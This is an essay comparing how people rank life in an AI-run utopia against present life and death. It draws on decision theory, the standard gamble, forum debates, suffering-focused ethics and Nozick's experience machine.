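# Ranking life in an AI-run utopia against present life and death

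## The three options and the six possible rankings

People who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe two extreme outcomes. In one, AI destroys humanity. In the other, AI does all the work that anyone needs done, disease disappears and people live in plenty. People disagree about how good the second outcome would be, and a few say they would rather die than live in it. In *the other side of the tidal wave*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Katja Grace (2023) put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10–20%. She wrote that the futures without extinction distressed her too, because so much of what she likes about the world would probably disappear. One commenter answered that the "good" ending seemed in many ways worse than sudden death. Others found the prospect thrilling.

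Reactions like these are rankings, or parts of rankings, of three options:

- Utopia (U) is life in a world of abundance, without disease or forced labour, in which AI does the necessary work and runs the main institutions.
- Present life (P) is an ordinary life under today's conditions, ending in death after a normal span.
- Death (D) is ceasing to exist now or soon, with no afterlife assumed.

A ranking lists the three options from best to worst, so someone who ranks them U > P > D would most like to live in the utopia and least like to die. All three descriptions leave some details open, and people's answers depend a good deal on how they fill them in.

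### Which death, whose life, and for how long

The word "death" has at least three meanings in these debates: one's own death now, one's own death after a normal lifespan, and the death of everybody. D, as defined above, is one's own death while the rest of the world carries on. Death after a normal lifespan is already part of P, so nobody can choose between it and present life. The same person may rank dying now and human extinction very differently. Ben Pace, commenting on Grace's post, wrote that the possibility of his own death did not especially bother him so long as civilisation lives on, and that this was part of why he so opposed extinction. The commenter who thought sudden death better than the good ending was answering a post about extinction, so the remark could refer to one's own death or to everybody's.

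People also put death low for different reasons. The essay *My attitude towards death* (2022) treats fearing death and loving life as psychologically distinct. Its writer felt the fear most strongly at primary school, and it had little to do with anything in particular that death would take away. Someone moved by fear will put D last whatever the alternatives are like, but someone moved by love of life puts D low because the life on offer contains things worth having. If utopia lacked those things, the second person would have no reason to rank U above D.

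The ranking can also depend on whom the choice is for. A person who picks U for herself changes only her own life, but if she picks it for humanity, she cures the sick and also ends the present way of life for everyone who wanted to keep it. If she is healthy and fond of her work, she may well rank P > U for herself and U > P for humanity, because so many others are neither. Some of the dread seems to be only about the collective choice. Another reader of Grace's post asked the commenter who preferred sudden death how distressing the good ending would be if it were opt-in, somewhere far away, and left the existing civilisation alone.

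Whether people can leave U matters at least as much. If U has a free and working exit, back to ordinary life or into death, the worst that can happen to an entrant is a wasted visit followed by whatever she would have chosen anyway. It is then hard to see how U could rank much below D. She might still distrust the exit, or fear that U would change her until she no longer wanted to use it. She might also point out that there is no ordinary life to return to once AI runs the main institutions everywhere. Grace similarly did not trust that anything would be reversible. Most people who rank U last are probably imagining a utopia they cannot leave.

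Comparing U with P also brings in length of life, since P ends in death after a normal span and a world without disease might delay death for a very long time. For some people, that is much of U's attraction. The essay *varieties of doom* lists missing out on an immortal future as a separate doom. Pace, asked to imagine losing his familiar surroundings, said that with more than a trillion lifetimes ahead of him, a forced move to another city would be just a new adventure. Two extra options help separate the value of a longer life from the value of better conditions: eighty years of utopia, and today's conditions without ageing. Someone who strongly prefers the ageless present to P, but barely prefers eighty years of utopia to P, wants the time and cares little about the abundance. Her age also matters. At eighty-five she would have only a few years left under P, compared with about sixty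 at twenty-five, so choosing P over U would not be far from choosing D over U.

Health researchers face the same difficulty and specify the duration in the question, which few people who argue about utopia do. In *A new method for valuing health*, respondents chose between dying now and living for ten years in a given state of health before dying.

### The six orderings

Three options make three pairs. Without ties, each pair has two possible answers, which gives eight combinations. Two of these are circular (utopia over present life, present life over death, and death over utopia, or the reverse). The other six are rankings.

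| Ordering | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| U > P > D | Someone who enjoys life and would like more of it, with less illness and drudgery. |
| P > U > D | Someone who lives for being needed, at work and at home, and would find utopia hollow but bearable. |
| P > D > U | Someone glad to be alive now who thinks that life in the care of machines would be a humiliation worse than not living. |
| U > D > P | Someone in constant pain, for whom only a cure would make it worth going on. |
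| D > U > P | Someone to whom all continued existence is a burden, though a lighter one where nobody is ill or poor. |
| D > P > U | Someone to whom existence is a burden and who prefers present life to utopia because it ends sooner. |

Most of the disagreement about AI is among people who rank present life above death but differ over whether life in an AI-run utopia belongs above both, between them, or below both. Rankings that put death above present life call for some caution as evidence of a person's values, because depression can produce them and treatment can remove them.

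A circular ranking can be understandable, because a person may judge each pair of options by a different quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which credits the point to Larry Temkin among others, gives the example of three cars. Speed may stand out when comparing the first with the second, safety when comparing the second with the third, and beauty when comparing the first with the third, so the three preferences may form a circle. In the same way, a person might compare U with P by comfort, P with D by what she would miss, and D with U by dignity, and end up with a circular ranking. The philosopher John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully specified option should not depend on what it is compared with.

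A more practical objection to circular preferences is the "money pump". A person with such preferences will accept a series of swaps, pay a small sum along the way, and end up with what she had at the start but less money. Since nobody can trade back out of D, the swaps here have to be of tickets for the outcomes, made before anyone cashes them in.

A person may also rank options as equal. Ties add seven orderings to the six (three with a tie for first place, three with a tie for last, and one with all three options equal). Or she may decline to compare the options at all. Decision theorists use "completeness" for the condition that a person can compare every pair of options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why that condition is contentious. If a preference is merely a disposition to choose, she cannot decline, because she will end up with one option or the other. But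 if a preference is a judgment that one option is better, she may have no such judgment, and many philosophers don't consider that irrational. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that she could fill in the missing comparisons without contradicting herself.

Refusing to compare seems a reasonable answer when an option is as unfamiliar as U. In a survey, this refusal can look the same as a tie, but a slight improvement to U distinguishes them. Someone who ranks U and P exactly equal will then choose U, while someone who cannot compare them will still be unable to.

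### Utopia by definition and utopia by description

People who rank U below D are often told that they have misunderstood the word "utopia". On this view, a utopia is the world that best satisfies a person's preferences, so if they hate being looked after, nobody there looks after them. One commenter on Grace's post had heard many times that the world could be however you like, "almost as if, definitionally, I should be happy".

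The argument is valid. Let U* be the best possible life by a person's own lights. Present life is one of the possible lives, so U* is at least as good as P. If she also prefers P to D, then she must prefer U* to D, and she can't consistently say that she would rather die than live in the utopia. But the definition also rules out every ranking with P above U, which is three of the six, including the ordinary wish to keep life as it is. (One ranking with death on top, D > U* > P, is still consistent, if she finds even the best possible life worse than none.) The premise assumes too much, because it rules out many people's stated views before anyone has described the utopia.

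The philosopher Robert Nozick took the definition literally in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In his model, people imagine worlds together with their inhabitants, and a world is a utopia if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world in which they would rather live. Bader's *The framework for utopia* explains why Nozick had to add that people may not specify what the inhabitants prefer. Without this rule, they could stipulate that everyone in a world thinks it the best possible, so any world would qualify and the definition would be empty. When Bader applies the model to real communities, he adds that staying in one doesn't show that people prefer it if force or the cost of moving keeps them there.

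Two consequences of the model count against using it to rank U, P and D. People with different ideas of the best world cannot share a utopia, so two people who both say U > P > D may have ranked quite different places. Someone might also coherently prefer death to a utopia in Nozick's sense, because he judged worlds by their institutions alone and, as Bader points out, such a world could be miserable in other respects.

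Tailoring a world to each person also cannot satisfy some preferences. When a commenter proposed personalised environments, Grace answered that this works if one's preferences "don't involve other people or the world". A doctor who wants sick people to need her can get only an imitation of that in a world without disease. The commenter who kept hearing the definitional reply similarly complained that the pleasure of discovery depends on the unknown and is spoiled when a machine could have supplied the answer all along. Someone else objected that nearly everything a person learns is already known to others. That is a fair answer for students but a weaker one for scientists, who want to find what nobody knows.

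Another commenter asked why someone in a post-scarcity utopia could not just alter their preferences and become a person who fully enjoys it. Perhaps they could, but then the standard for judging the utopia would change too. Bader makes this point about Nozick's model, where preferences must stay fixed for there to be a determinate answer about which arrangement is best. A person who says today that she would rather die than live in U is judging U by her present values.

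The question is a real one only if U is defined by a description: abundance, no disease, no forced labour, and AI in charge of the necessary work and the main institutions. Nothing in that description entails that a given person would like U, so she can rank it first, second or last without contradicting herself, and others can learn something about her from her ranking. The drawback is that no description is complete. Two people who agree about everything they value may still rank U differently if one pictures long summers among friends and the other pictures a very well-run nursing home.

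### From order to strength

An ordering also leaves out how much better one option is than another. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent U > P > D, but so do 100, 99 and 0, or 100, 1 and 0. Someone with the second scale thinks present life is almost as good as utopia, while someone with the third thinks it is barely better than death. These two people would respond very differently to an offer of utopia that carried some risk of death.

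That offer is the usual way to measure the distances. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed locating the middle option by using lotteries between the other two. Health researchers call this procedure the standard gamble. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on Tissue- and Implant-based Breast Reconstruction?* (2025), the interviewer offered each patient a choice between an intermediate outcome for certain and a gamble between her most and least preferred outcomes. The interviewer started with a 100% chance of the best outcome and lowered it until the patient chose the intermediate one.

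Take someone who holds U > P > D and write u for the value she gives an option, with u(U) = 1 and u(D) = 0. She can have P for certain, or a lottery with a chance p of U and a chance 1 − p of D. At p = 1 she takes the lottery and at p = 0 she keeps P. Somewhere in between she finds the two equally good, and at that point

u(P) = p × u(U) + (1 − p) × u(D) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

*A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures in glioma in the UK* (2025) uses the same rule to value health states, with perfect health as the best outcome and immediate death as the worst.

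Suppose her answer is p = 0.9. The step from death to present life is then 0.9 and the step from present life to utopia is 0.1, so the first is nine times as large as the second. She would accept utopia at a 5% risk of death, since that lottery is worth 0.95 to her and P is worth 0.9, but she would refuse it at a 15% risk, where it is worth 0.85. Someone who answers 0.5 has two equal steps and would accept a risk of death of up to 50%. For someone who answers 0.99, the ratio is 99 to 1. All three people rank U > P > D, but the recommendations from models that trade a risk of death for a better future will be very different for each of them. The end points 1 and 0 are a convention, and changing them does not change the ratio. If death is 0 and utopia is 50, present life is worth 45 to the first person and the ratio is still 9 to 1.

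We can't use p to compare how good or bad the options are for different people. Two people may share an ordering and a p of 0.9 even though the options range, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "from living hell to a dream come true" for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

The method also requires that some p exists. None exists for a person who would refuse utopia at any risk of death, however small. Many people believe they would refuse any risk of death for $10. The encyclopedia answers that they would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite a very small chance of being run over. This is a good answer, and it is stronger when the prize is utopia.

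A harder problem is that p may reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as how much she values each option. Under standard expected utility theory, raising the risk of death from 0 to 5% is exactly as bad for a person as raising it from 50 to 55%. Stefánsson argues in *Gambling with Death* (2017) that this is too strict and that one can rationally care about the level of risk from which a change starts. If he is right, an answer of 0.9 might come from someone who thinks utopia is vastly better than present life but hates to risk a life that is safe. Her caution raises p, which makes utopia look like a smaller improvement than she thinks it is. The nine-to-one ratio holds for people who weigh risks in the standard way.

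The certain outcome must be the middle option, so someone who ranks P > U > D chooses between U for certain and a lottery between P and D. We therefore need to know whether the person ranks death last before using the method. *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* gives a test for this. A patient who would accept a treatment with no chance of success, and so certain death, regards her condition as worse than being dead. By the same test, an inhabitant of U who would take that treatment ranks U below D.

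When the ordering is P > D > U, the person compares certain death with a lottery that gives a chance q of present life and a chance 1 − q of utopia. With u(P) = 1 and u(U) = 0, she is indifferent when u(D) = q. If she is indifferent at q = 0.75, moving death to zero and keeping present life at 1 means subtracting 0.75 from each value and dividing by 0.25. This puts utopia at −3, three times as far below death as present life is above it. For someone with the same ordering and q = 0.1, utopia is at about −0.11. That is only just worse than death, and a slightly more favorable description of utopia might lead her to rank it above death.

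Interviewers use this form of the gamble for the worst states of health. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data* calls the worst state the "pits". Respondents who thought the pits worse than death chose between certain death and a gamble on full health or the pits. The researchers recorded the negative of the indifference probability, which keeps every score at −1 or above. Scored this way, the person with q = 0.75 would give utopia −0.75 instead of −3.

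When the ranking is P > D > U, the gamble works as a measure only if she cannot leave the utopia. If she could die as soon as she arrived, losing the lottery would mean little more than a short, unpleasant visit, so almost any chance of present life would be worth taking.

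## Rankings people have stated in debates about AI

People who argue about AI online seldom rank all three options. They usually compare two in passing. In her post about the tidal wave, Grace listed things she expected superhuman AI to end or badly disrupt, including writing, explaining things to people, taking pride in skills, and friendships in which people are useful to each other. She doubted the replacements would be any good. That puts present life above the future she expected, but she didn't rank that future against death. She could find futures with survivors distressing and still consider them far less bad than extinction. Her words fit both P > U > D and P > D > U.

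She may not have been thinking of U. When a reader asked what future she was imagining, she replied that there were many possibilities, some of them good. She was alarmed that very powerful processes would replace everything in her life while she was busy trying not to die. She thought people would be much less calm about even a smaller change, such as a forced move to New York City, if it were really about to happen. This is an objection to how people would get to U, and someone could hold it while expecting to like living there.

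### A good ending worse than sudden death

The commenter who brought up sudden death explained that to enjoy life they needed to be useful, have political capital, change things in the world, compete for status, take part in an economy of people like themselves, and have natural relationships with "unartificial people". They expected every human skill and interaction to slowly become a commodity in what they called the "good OpenAI ending". That seemed to them strictly worse "in a lot of ways" than dying suddenly in a fireball.

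P > D > U seems the likelier reading, because the commenter called these things essential to enjoying life and expected the good ending to take them away. They might instead hold P > U > D, since U could be worse than death in a lot of ways and still be better overall, for example because nobody in U has cancer. A life with no enjoyment might only be about as good as death, so for U to rank below death, it must also contain something bad. The commenter didn't say what that was. Perhaps it was having to watch the loss, since they described it as slow and the death as sudden.

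Another reader asked how much of this came down to winning zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, and what the good ending would be for the losers. The commenter replied that the status games they liked have terms everyone accepts, a fairly even start and regular resets, and that people can respect a player who loses. They added that being useful takes nothing from anybody ("My laptop is useful and so am I"). In politics, they wanted humans to shape history and outsiders to have some chance of winning through boldness. They feared that politicians, lobbyists and the heads of AI labs would instead decide everything forever.

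Someone who agreed added that a contest can be zero-sum between two players and still benefit everyone else. If two runners both speed up, neither gains on the other, but the spectators get a better race. Competing at telling jokes or giving to charity also leaves others better off, whereas competing to own the largest gold chain wastes resources. The same person pointed out a worse problem with the good ending. Being useful means doing something that would otherwise go undone, or be done only by giving up something else. If AI does everything important, such as providing healthcare, people will have only unimportant things left to do, such as playing computer games.

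That supports the commenter's main complaint, which applies to U by definition because AI does the necessary work there. People in U also lack political agency by definition, at least over the main institutions. One reader had long wanted a high-status office that attracts the interesting political fights but has little control over policy, while a boring administrator governs. Such an office would preserve political contests in U, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the outcome to matter. Status games and human company could easily survive there.

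Somebody also asked whether a Heaven run by a benevolent and omnipotent god would be impossible to enjoy. The answer was that it could be enjoyed, and that "Fun Theory", a series of LessWrong essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky about what would make a utopia worth living in, describes one such place. If the commenter accepts this, they don't object to an all-powerful caretaker in itself, and a better description of U might lead them to rank it above death.

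### People who would take the theme park

One reader shared much of Grace's dread but ranked the options the other way. They were middle-aged and had spent much of their youth learning software that is now obsolete. When the internet made interesting information abundant, they turned to learning skills and creating things. AI was now sapping their motivation for both, and they felt "adrift and rudderless". Yet they would choose a world that was essentially a theme park full of delightful experience machines over the present world "with all its sorrows", and would "certainly" choose it over extinction. Their greater certainty about the second choice suggests that they also rank extinction below the present world, which gives U > P > D. Feeling miserable about U is therefore poor evidence that a person ranks it low.

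The phrase about sorrows may make this a choice for humanity, because the world's sorrows fall mostly on other people. Another commenter said more plainly that they disliked the present state of the universe mainly because people keep dying and hurting.

Others wanted U for themselves. One said they liked their present life but would probably have much more fun in the future, even if the head of a leading AI lab had total control of it and a superintelligence that obeyed him. This is U > P > D by a large margin, since they would prefer even a version of U that many people would call a dictatorship. Another looked forward to a private world built to their taste and would happily never see 99.9999999% of humanity again, which is all but about eight people. This person thought anyone who disagreed was "being insane", because you can take whatever you like with you, including other people who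 consent to come. Requiring consent limits this, because a man whose happiness depends on his daughter's company can't take her with him if she prefers a world of her own.

These comments don't show how common each ranking is, because they come from people who chose to read a forum where superintelligence and the abolition of ageing are old topics, and then to answer a post about distress. Nobody asked them to rank three options or gave them the same utopia to picture. Some surely exaggerated, since it is easy to write that one would rather die in a fireball. The comments also don't show whether a ranking comes from a person's values or from a passing mood. One reader suggested that anyone whom AI would stop from thinking, learning or being proud had a severe psychological issue and should perhaps get help, but a few paragraphs on a forum can't settle whether that is true. The reasons people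 gave are more useful than the number of people who gave them, because anyone can check whether a reason would apply in U.

### Chess engines and the easier route

The best evidence in the discussion that people can enjoy doing what machines do better came from a chess player. A grandmaster would beat this player in 90–95% of games, a player of world championship level would beat a grandmaster by about 8.5 to 1.5 in a ten-game match, and the chess program Stockfish, running on a phone, would beat a world champion in almost every game. The player still enjoyed chess more than before, because after a game against a human they could use an engine to explore the position and find out which moves would have worked. They expected superintelligence to offer the same kind of tutoring in every intellectual field.

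Most other claims in the discussion are predictions, whereas people really do play chess this way. But chess was always a game, and nobody needed the result of an amateur's match before computers either. The example answers Grace's worry about pride in skills and does little for her worry about being of use. A nurse whose patients no longer need her has lost something that the chess player never had. (Whether people can find a purpose where nothing needs doing is a question that the philosophers Bernard Suits and Nick Bostrom treat at length.)

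Chess also depends on a rule against consulting an engine during a serious game, which the opponent has every reason to enforce. Outside games there may be no such rule. This bothered the commenter who feared that machines would spoil discovery, because the easier technology would be "right there". The complaint is about having an easier way to the same result and declining it, which is different from knowing that somebody else is better. Most people have always lived with the latter. Someone who walks up a mountain beside a cable car gets the same exercise and view as before the cable car existed. But she no longer has to walk to reach the top, and for some people that need was part of what made the walk worthwhile.

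Another commenter proposed removing the shortcut. People could tell the AI not to reveal the theory of everything because they wanted to work it out themselves. Anyone who wanted the answer could hear it, but the AI would then stop them from spoiling it for others. The commenter recognized that people would be tempted to cheat, perhaps by secretly asking for 20 extra IQ points and a university education, or just for the ability to run ten times faster when nobody was looking. It would also be unfair to make people with low IQs stay as they are. And as differences between people disappear, people lose some of their reason to rely on each other, because even friends have different roles, such as making the jokes or deciding when the rest hesitate.

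This commenter suggested that AI could police the boundaries between groups that want different amounts of help. People in these groups would then struggle only because an AI had agreed not to help them. That might suit someone who misses difficulty, but it would probably annoy someone who resents being looked after.

The person troubled by the easier route had heard a gentler version from a friend, in which the AI does its own thing elsewhere while people live basically normal lives, except that death is optional and the AI sometimes helps with hard coordination problems. They could "almost get behind this", which is close to the ageless version of present life with U existing alongside it. They still feared that there would be no going back and that they and the people they loved might change in ways that now seemed alien. They wanted to believe that strong AI would be great, thought they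 might be missing something, and were partly terrified. This is better read as a refusal to rank U and P than as a tie.

One reader suspected status quo bias and asked people to replace "AI" with "industrial revolution", since most would rather live today than in the Middle Ages. The comparison has some force, but people who prefer today grew up in it, so the same bias could explain their answer too. Another person replied that people who expected to lose what they liked were often right, and that this was sad even if the change was good overall. One commenter recalled peasants who bet that the world would always need food, and who starved when someone powerful built a factory on their fields. Another argued that past machines replaced muscles and left human brains in charge, but that AI will not. If so, history is weaker evidence for both the hopeful and the fearful view of AI.

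At least one commenter thought comparing the utopia with present life was pointless, because humanity would almost certainly die without an AI utopia. On that assumption, only the choice between the utopia and death matters, so a person who ranks present life first, the utopia second and death last (P > U > D) should help to build the utopia.

### Accepting the human condition of 2010

In January 2024 Hayven Frienby asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, why humanity could not accept the human condition as it was before smarter-than-human AI seemed possible. Frienby described a world in which humans stay the dominant intelligent species for more than about 10,000 years. Nobody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), uploads a mind or extends life beyond the modest gains of modern medicine, and everyone dies within about a century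 of being born. By 15 January Frienby had added a note saying that a permanent halt to technological progress no longer seemed realistic, but this did not change Frienby's ranking of the two worlds.

The simplest reply was that such a world might be fine, apart from its treatment of animals, but that a world with the new technologies would be much better. Frienby answered partly by pointing to the danger, writing that a guaranteed collapse of civilisation without AGI would be better than creating AGI with a chance of extinction above 5%.

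That statement implies how highly Frienby valued collapse. If extinction has a value of 0 and a future in which AGI goes well has a value of 1, then creating AGI with a risk r of extinction is worth 1 − r. If Frienby prefers collapse whenever r is above 0.05, then collapse is worth at least 0.95. So Frienby thought a good AI future was barely better than collapse, if better at all. Frienby pointed out that people have recovered from collapse several times, which makes the figure less strange. Someone who expected far more from AI would value collapse much lower and accept a larger risk.

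### Nothing forever or a perfect utopia

When others brought up the vast number of people who might live in the future, Frienby replied that the quality of lives matters, not their number or length. Frienby also leaned towards avoiding suffering, and argued that in any imperfect world more inhabitants means more suffering, so a smaller population is morally better.

One participant then offered Frienby a choice between two scenarios:

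- A is Frienby's own perfect utopia forever, plus one second of the mildest headache.
- B is nothing forever, after a painless collapse of the whole universe.

The participant thought A was far better, even though B contains less suffering. Anyone who agrees must put some value on happiness, and should therefore take seriously the chance that technology will make the future much happier.

Frienby chose B because serious suffering might emerge later in A, and said the headache was not a factor. Frienby also said that happiness is too subjective to measure, whereas the causes of suffering are much the same across times, places and species. The participant pointed out that serious suffering could not emerge in a utopia that stayed perfect *forever*. Frienby apologised for the misunderstanding and said this condition made A much more attractive, though "not necessarily from a moral perspective".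 Frienby was no longer sure which to prefer, finding A more interesting although the "moral calculus" still pointed to B.

Frienby's moral calculus belongs to suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give preventing suffering varying degrees of priority over creating happiness. If H is the total happiness in a world and S is its total suffering, an ordinary utilitarian, who counts the two equally, values the world at H − S. On a moderate suffering-focused view, its value is H − kS, with k greater than 1. If k is 10, ten units of happiness make up for one unit of suffering. On the strict view, often called negative utilitarianism, happiness doesn't count and the world's value is −S.

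Suppose the utopia, A, contains a million units of happiness and a one-second headache that counts as 0.001 units of suffering. With k at 10, A is worth 999,999.99 and the empty world, B, is worth 0, so A ranks far higher. On the strict view, A is worth −0.001 and B is still worth 0, so B ranks higher. More happiness can't change this result, because H does not appear in the strict formula. The highest value any world can have on this view is zero, and an empty world is certain to have it.

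On a threshold view, happiness can make up for a headache, but no amount of it can make up for severe suffering such as torture. Frienby's first answer fits this view better than the strict one, because Frienby dismissed the headache and worried about something worse. Once the participant had ruled out anything worse, A would be better on the threshold view, and B would still be better only on the strict view.

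Its critics object that it implies we should destroy all life. On the strict view, a painless end to all life would be better than a world of very happy people, one of whom will someday stub a toe. The philosopher R. N. Smart made a similar point in a 1958 reply to Karl Popper, using the example of a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Defenders often answer that killing people against their will is wrong, and that real attempts would cause terrible suffering. Those are good reasons not to try it, but they don't apply to Frienby's choice, in which the universe ends without anyone killing anyone.

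A better defence is that the absence of happiness in an empty universe is bad for no one, because nobody is there to miss it, while the headache is bad for somebody. A defender can add that one person's joy doesn't compensate another for pain. But the person with the headache in A may be the same person who later enjoys the utopia. If she gladly accepts one second of mild pain for an endless life she loves, the strict view implies that she chose badly. That is hard to believe and counts heavily against the strict view, whereas the threshold view avoids the problem.

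The difficulty of measuring happiness doesn't justify the strict view either. It might justify rough estimates, but setting H to zero is itself a very confident estimate. We also know something about what causes happiness, since people in most times and places have enjoyed food, company and play.

Suffering-focused ethics also can't explain why Frienby preferred the world of 2010, with its cancer, war and factory farms, to U, which has no disease or forced labour. Unless the AI creates new suffering, a suffering-focused thinker should rank U above P, and the strict version, applied to everybody, gives D > U > P. The preference is even harder to explain because Frienby's main cause was animal welfare, yet the proposal would extend today's conditions for 10,000 years. Asked about this, Frienby saw no reason to think that AGI would treat animals better than people do. Another participant, who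 didn't trust humans to improve animals' lives any time soon, noted that AGI might wipe everyone out in an instant, apparently meaning that this would at least help the animals.

Frienby also called extinction "a uniquely tragic event" and said that dying is bad. Someone who thinks that an empty universe is the best outcome can't easily regard extinction as a tragedy. Frienby seems to have held several rankings at once: a moral one with an empty universe at the top, a personal one in which a safe utopia was at least tempting, and a political one that put present life above both.

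### Biological, mortal and Earthbound

The political ranking also rested partly on an idea unrelated to suffering, about what makes someone human. A participant had argued that the universe could support far more minds if people converted as much matter as possible into computers that run simulated lives. Such a future would have much more potential value than the world of 2010 unless those lives had little or no value. Frienby gave them little value, writing that they would be machines with some human heritage, because to be human is to be "biological, mortal, and Earthbound". On this view, a person who loses those traits becomes something else, so digitising humanity would destroy it.

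If this is right, a utopia of ageless people is a form of extinction, because its inhabitants, however happy, would be our successors rather than us. The ranking for humanity would be P first, with U and D close together far below.

The argument works only if all three traits are essential to being human and losing one's humanity takes away most of a life's value. The first premise is doubtful. Astronauts have spent months in orbit, and nobody thinks they stopped being human. A woman cured of ageing could still die in an accident, and it would be odd if she stopped being human on her 123rd birthday. Frienby could reply that knowing life will end within a normal span is what matters, because this shapes people's plans and makes room for new generations. That argument is more promising, but it is about the benefits of mortality rather than what counts as human.

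Frienby undermined the second premise in the same reply by valuing biological sentient life in general, including other animals and aliens, if they exist. Aliens are neither human nor Earthbound, so of the three traits only biology seems to matter for value, with mortality perhaps a condition that all known organisms happen to meet. But U, as defined here, doesn't require anybody to give up a biological body, so the objection to digital people doesn't apply to U.

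Frienby also had practical reasons for rejecting life extension. Another participant had asked why a world without AGI must also go without life extension, when people could still pursue it with more difficulty. Frienby answered that the two are linked in practice, though not inherently, because human intelligence may not be enough to defeat ageing and cancer. Frienby thought that without AGI the research would probably take centuries, and that climate change or inequality could weaken humanity first. Frienby also thought that AGI and life extension come from the same refusal to accept natural limits, and that attempts to escape death would probably cause more death than they prevented. People should expect little soon from research that may fail or take centuries, but that is no reason to give it up. The case for dying at eighty rests on the claim that people who try to escape death will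 end up building AGI or something else as dangerous.

### Existence at any price

Some people at the other extreme would accept any amount of pain to avoid ceasing to exist. One forum user reported knowing somebody who was ready to cook in a lava lake forever if it meant continuing to exist. Asked whether this person expected to keep that preference while in the lava, the user said yes, but admitted extrapolating "forever" from a comment read almost three years earlier. That is weak evidence about anyone's values, but a LessWrong commenter stated a similar view first-hand, writing that an eternity of torture in Hell is better than ceasing to exist, though an eternity of happiness is much better.

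Someone who says she would choose the lava lake over death may mean one of two things. She may predict that at every moment in the lake she would still rather go on, or she may expect to beg for death and choose the lake anyway. A comfortable person has little evidence for the prediction, and one critic remarked that any professional torturer could make people who talk this way choose death fairly quickly. That reply doesn't apply to the second claim, but it means condemning her future self to something she will always want to end and can't.

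One commenter who shares this view says that, faced with a future of total, mind-crushing suffering, she would still prefer to spend the lifetime of the universe "building castles in my head", checking now and then whether the suffering had stopped. A person who can do that has kept much of her mind, so the suffering she is ranking may not be as complete as described, because she can still retreat into her thoughts.

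One commenter put the view in mathematical terms. She gave both eternal torture and ceasing to exist a value of minus infinity, but made the infinity for ceasing to exist larger, as the set of real numbers is larger than the set of integers. Any chance of minus infinity, however small, gives an expected value of minus infinity, so by this measure a one-in-a-billion risk of ceasing to exist is as bad as a certainty. She could avoid this problem by always minimising the chance of ceasing to exist and considering other things only to break ties, but then she should never cross a street for pleasure, because crossing slightly raises that chance.

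The view also changes where present life ranks. P ends in death, so for this person it delays the worst outcome by some decades. She will rank U first if it offers a better chance of never dying, whether life there is pleasant or unpleasant. The reader who chose the theme park has the same ordering, U > P > D, but because of what the theme park contains.

A gamble discussed on LessWrong distinguishes these people's views better than their rankings do. A superintelligence offers a 98% chance of utopia and a 2% chance of billions of years of suffering, and anyone who declines ceases to exist. If utopia is worth 1, non-existence 0 and the suffering −h, the gamble is worth 0.98 − 0.02h. This is better than non-existence if h is below 49, meaning the suffering is less than 49 times as bad as utopia is good. People with moderate views can disagree about whether h is below 49, but the odds would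 not matter to a strict suffering-focused thinker, who would always refuse, or to someone who prefers torture to ceasing to exist, who would always accept. One commenter added that the offer is itself encouraging, since a superintelligence that asks for consent is more likely to be kind.

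## Nozick's experience machine and the experiments on it

The reader who would have chosen a theme park full of experience machines was using a term from philosophy. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You could pick two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two. Inside the tank, you would believe everything was really happening. Others could plug in too, so you would not have to stay out to look after them. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

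Life in the experience machine resembles life in an AI-run utopia in being pleasant and in depending on technology that somebody else runs. But the utopia can be entirely real, so an objection to life in the machine does not necessarily apply to life in the utopia.

### Reasons for staying out

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing the machine. People want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he wrote of someone who has spent years in the tank that "there's no way he is", meaning that the person is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. Finally, the machine limits people to a human-made world, which shuts out any deeper reality of the kind some users of psychedelic drugs hope to reach.

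He added that plugging in is "a kind of suicide". This was part of his point about character, that the witty or loving person has gone, though something in the tank is still having a good time. For anyone who agrees, M is close to D. But Nozick didn't rank M and D. When he returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), he set aside comparisons with terrible alternatives, such as a life of torture, and asked only whether life in the machine would be the best life. His answer gives P > M.

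Some philosophers have taken the idea that plugging in is suicide more literally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes Bramble's worry that the machine might have to replace your consciousness with a different one. Belshaw thinks the machine would have to alter the mind of a person of ordinary talents so much to make him believe he rivals Proust that he might not survive. In that case, choosing M would mean dying and being replaced by a contented stranger, and nobody would have a selfish reason to do that. The encyclopedia replies that the thought experiment implicitly guarantees that the person survives. This is fair, since the question is what makes a life good, not how the machine works.

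Nozick also imagined improved machines. A "transformation machine" would first turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a "result machine" would bring about in the real world any result you would have brought about yourself. He thought something was still missing, because such machines live our lives for us. In 1989 he considered an illusion shared by everyone, with all the people you care about in the same tank. He thought this might be less objectionable than being alone in an illusion, but he still objected.

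### What the refusal would prove

Nozick's readers have mostly used the machine against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. The argument runs as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, the life with the better balance of pleasure over pain is better for the person who lives it.
2. Life in the machine has the better balance.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine is better for her.
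4. But most people, thinking only of their own good, rank real life above the machine.
5. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself, and not only because they enjoy it.
6. So hedonism is probably false.

The appeal to the best explanation is necessary because a majority can be wrong about what is good. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. Nozick claimed that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it. In support, he argued that few of us would wish our children a happy life in which their friends only pretend to admire them and their partners secretly deceive them.

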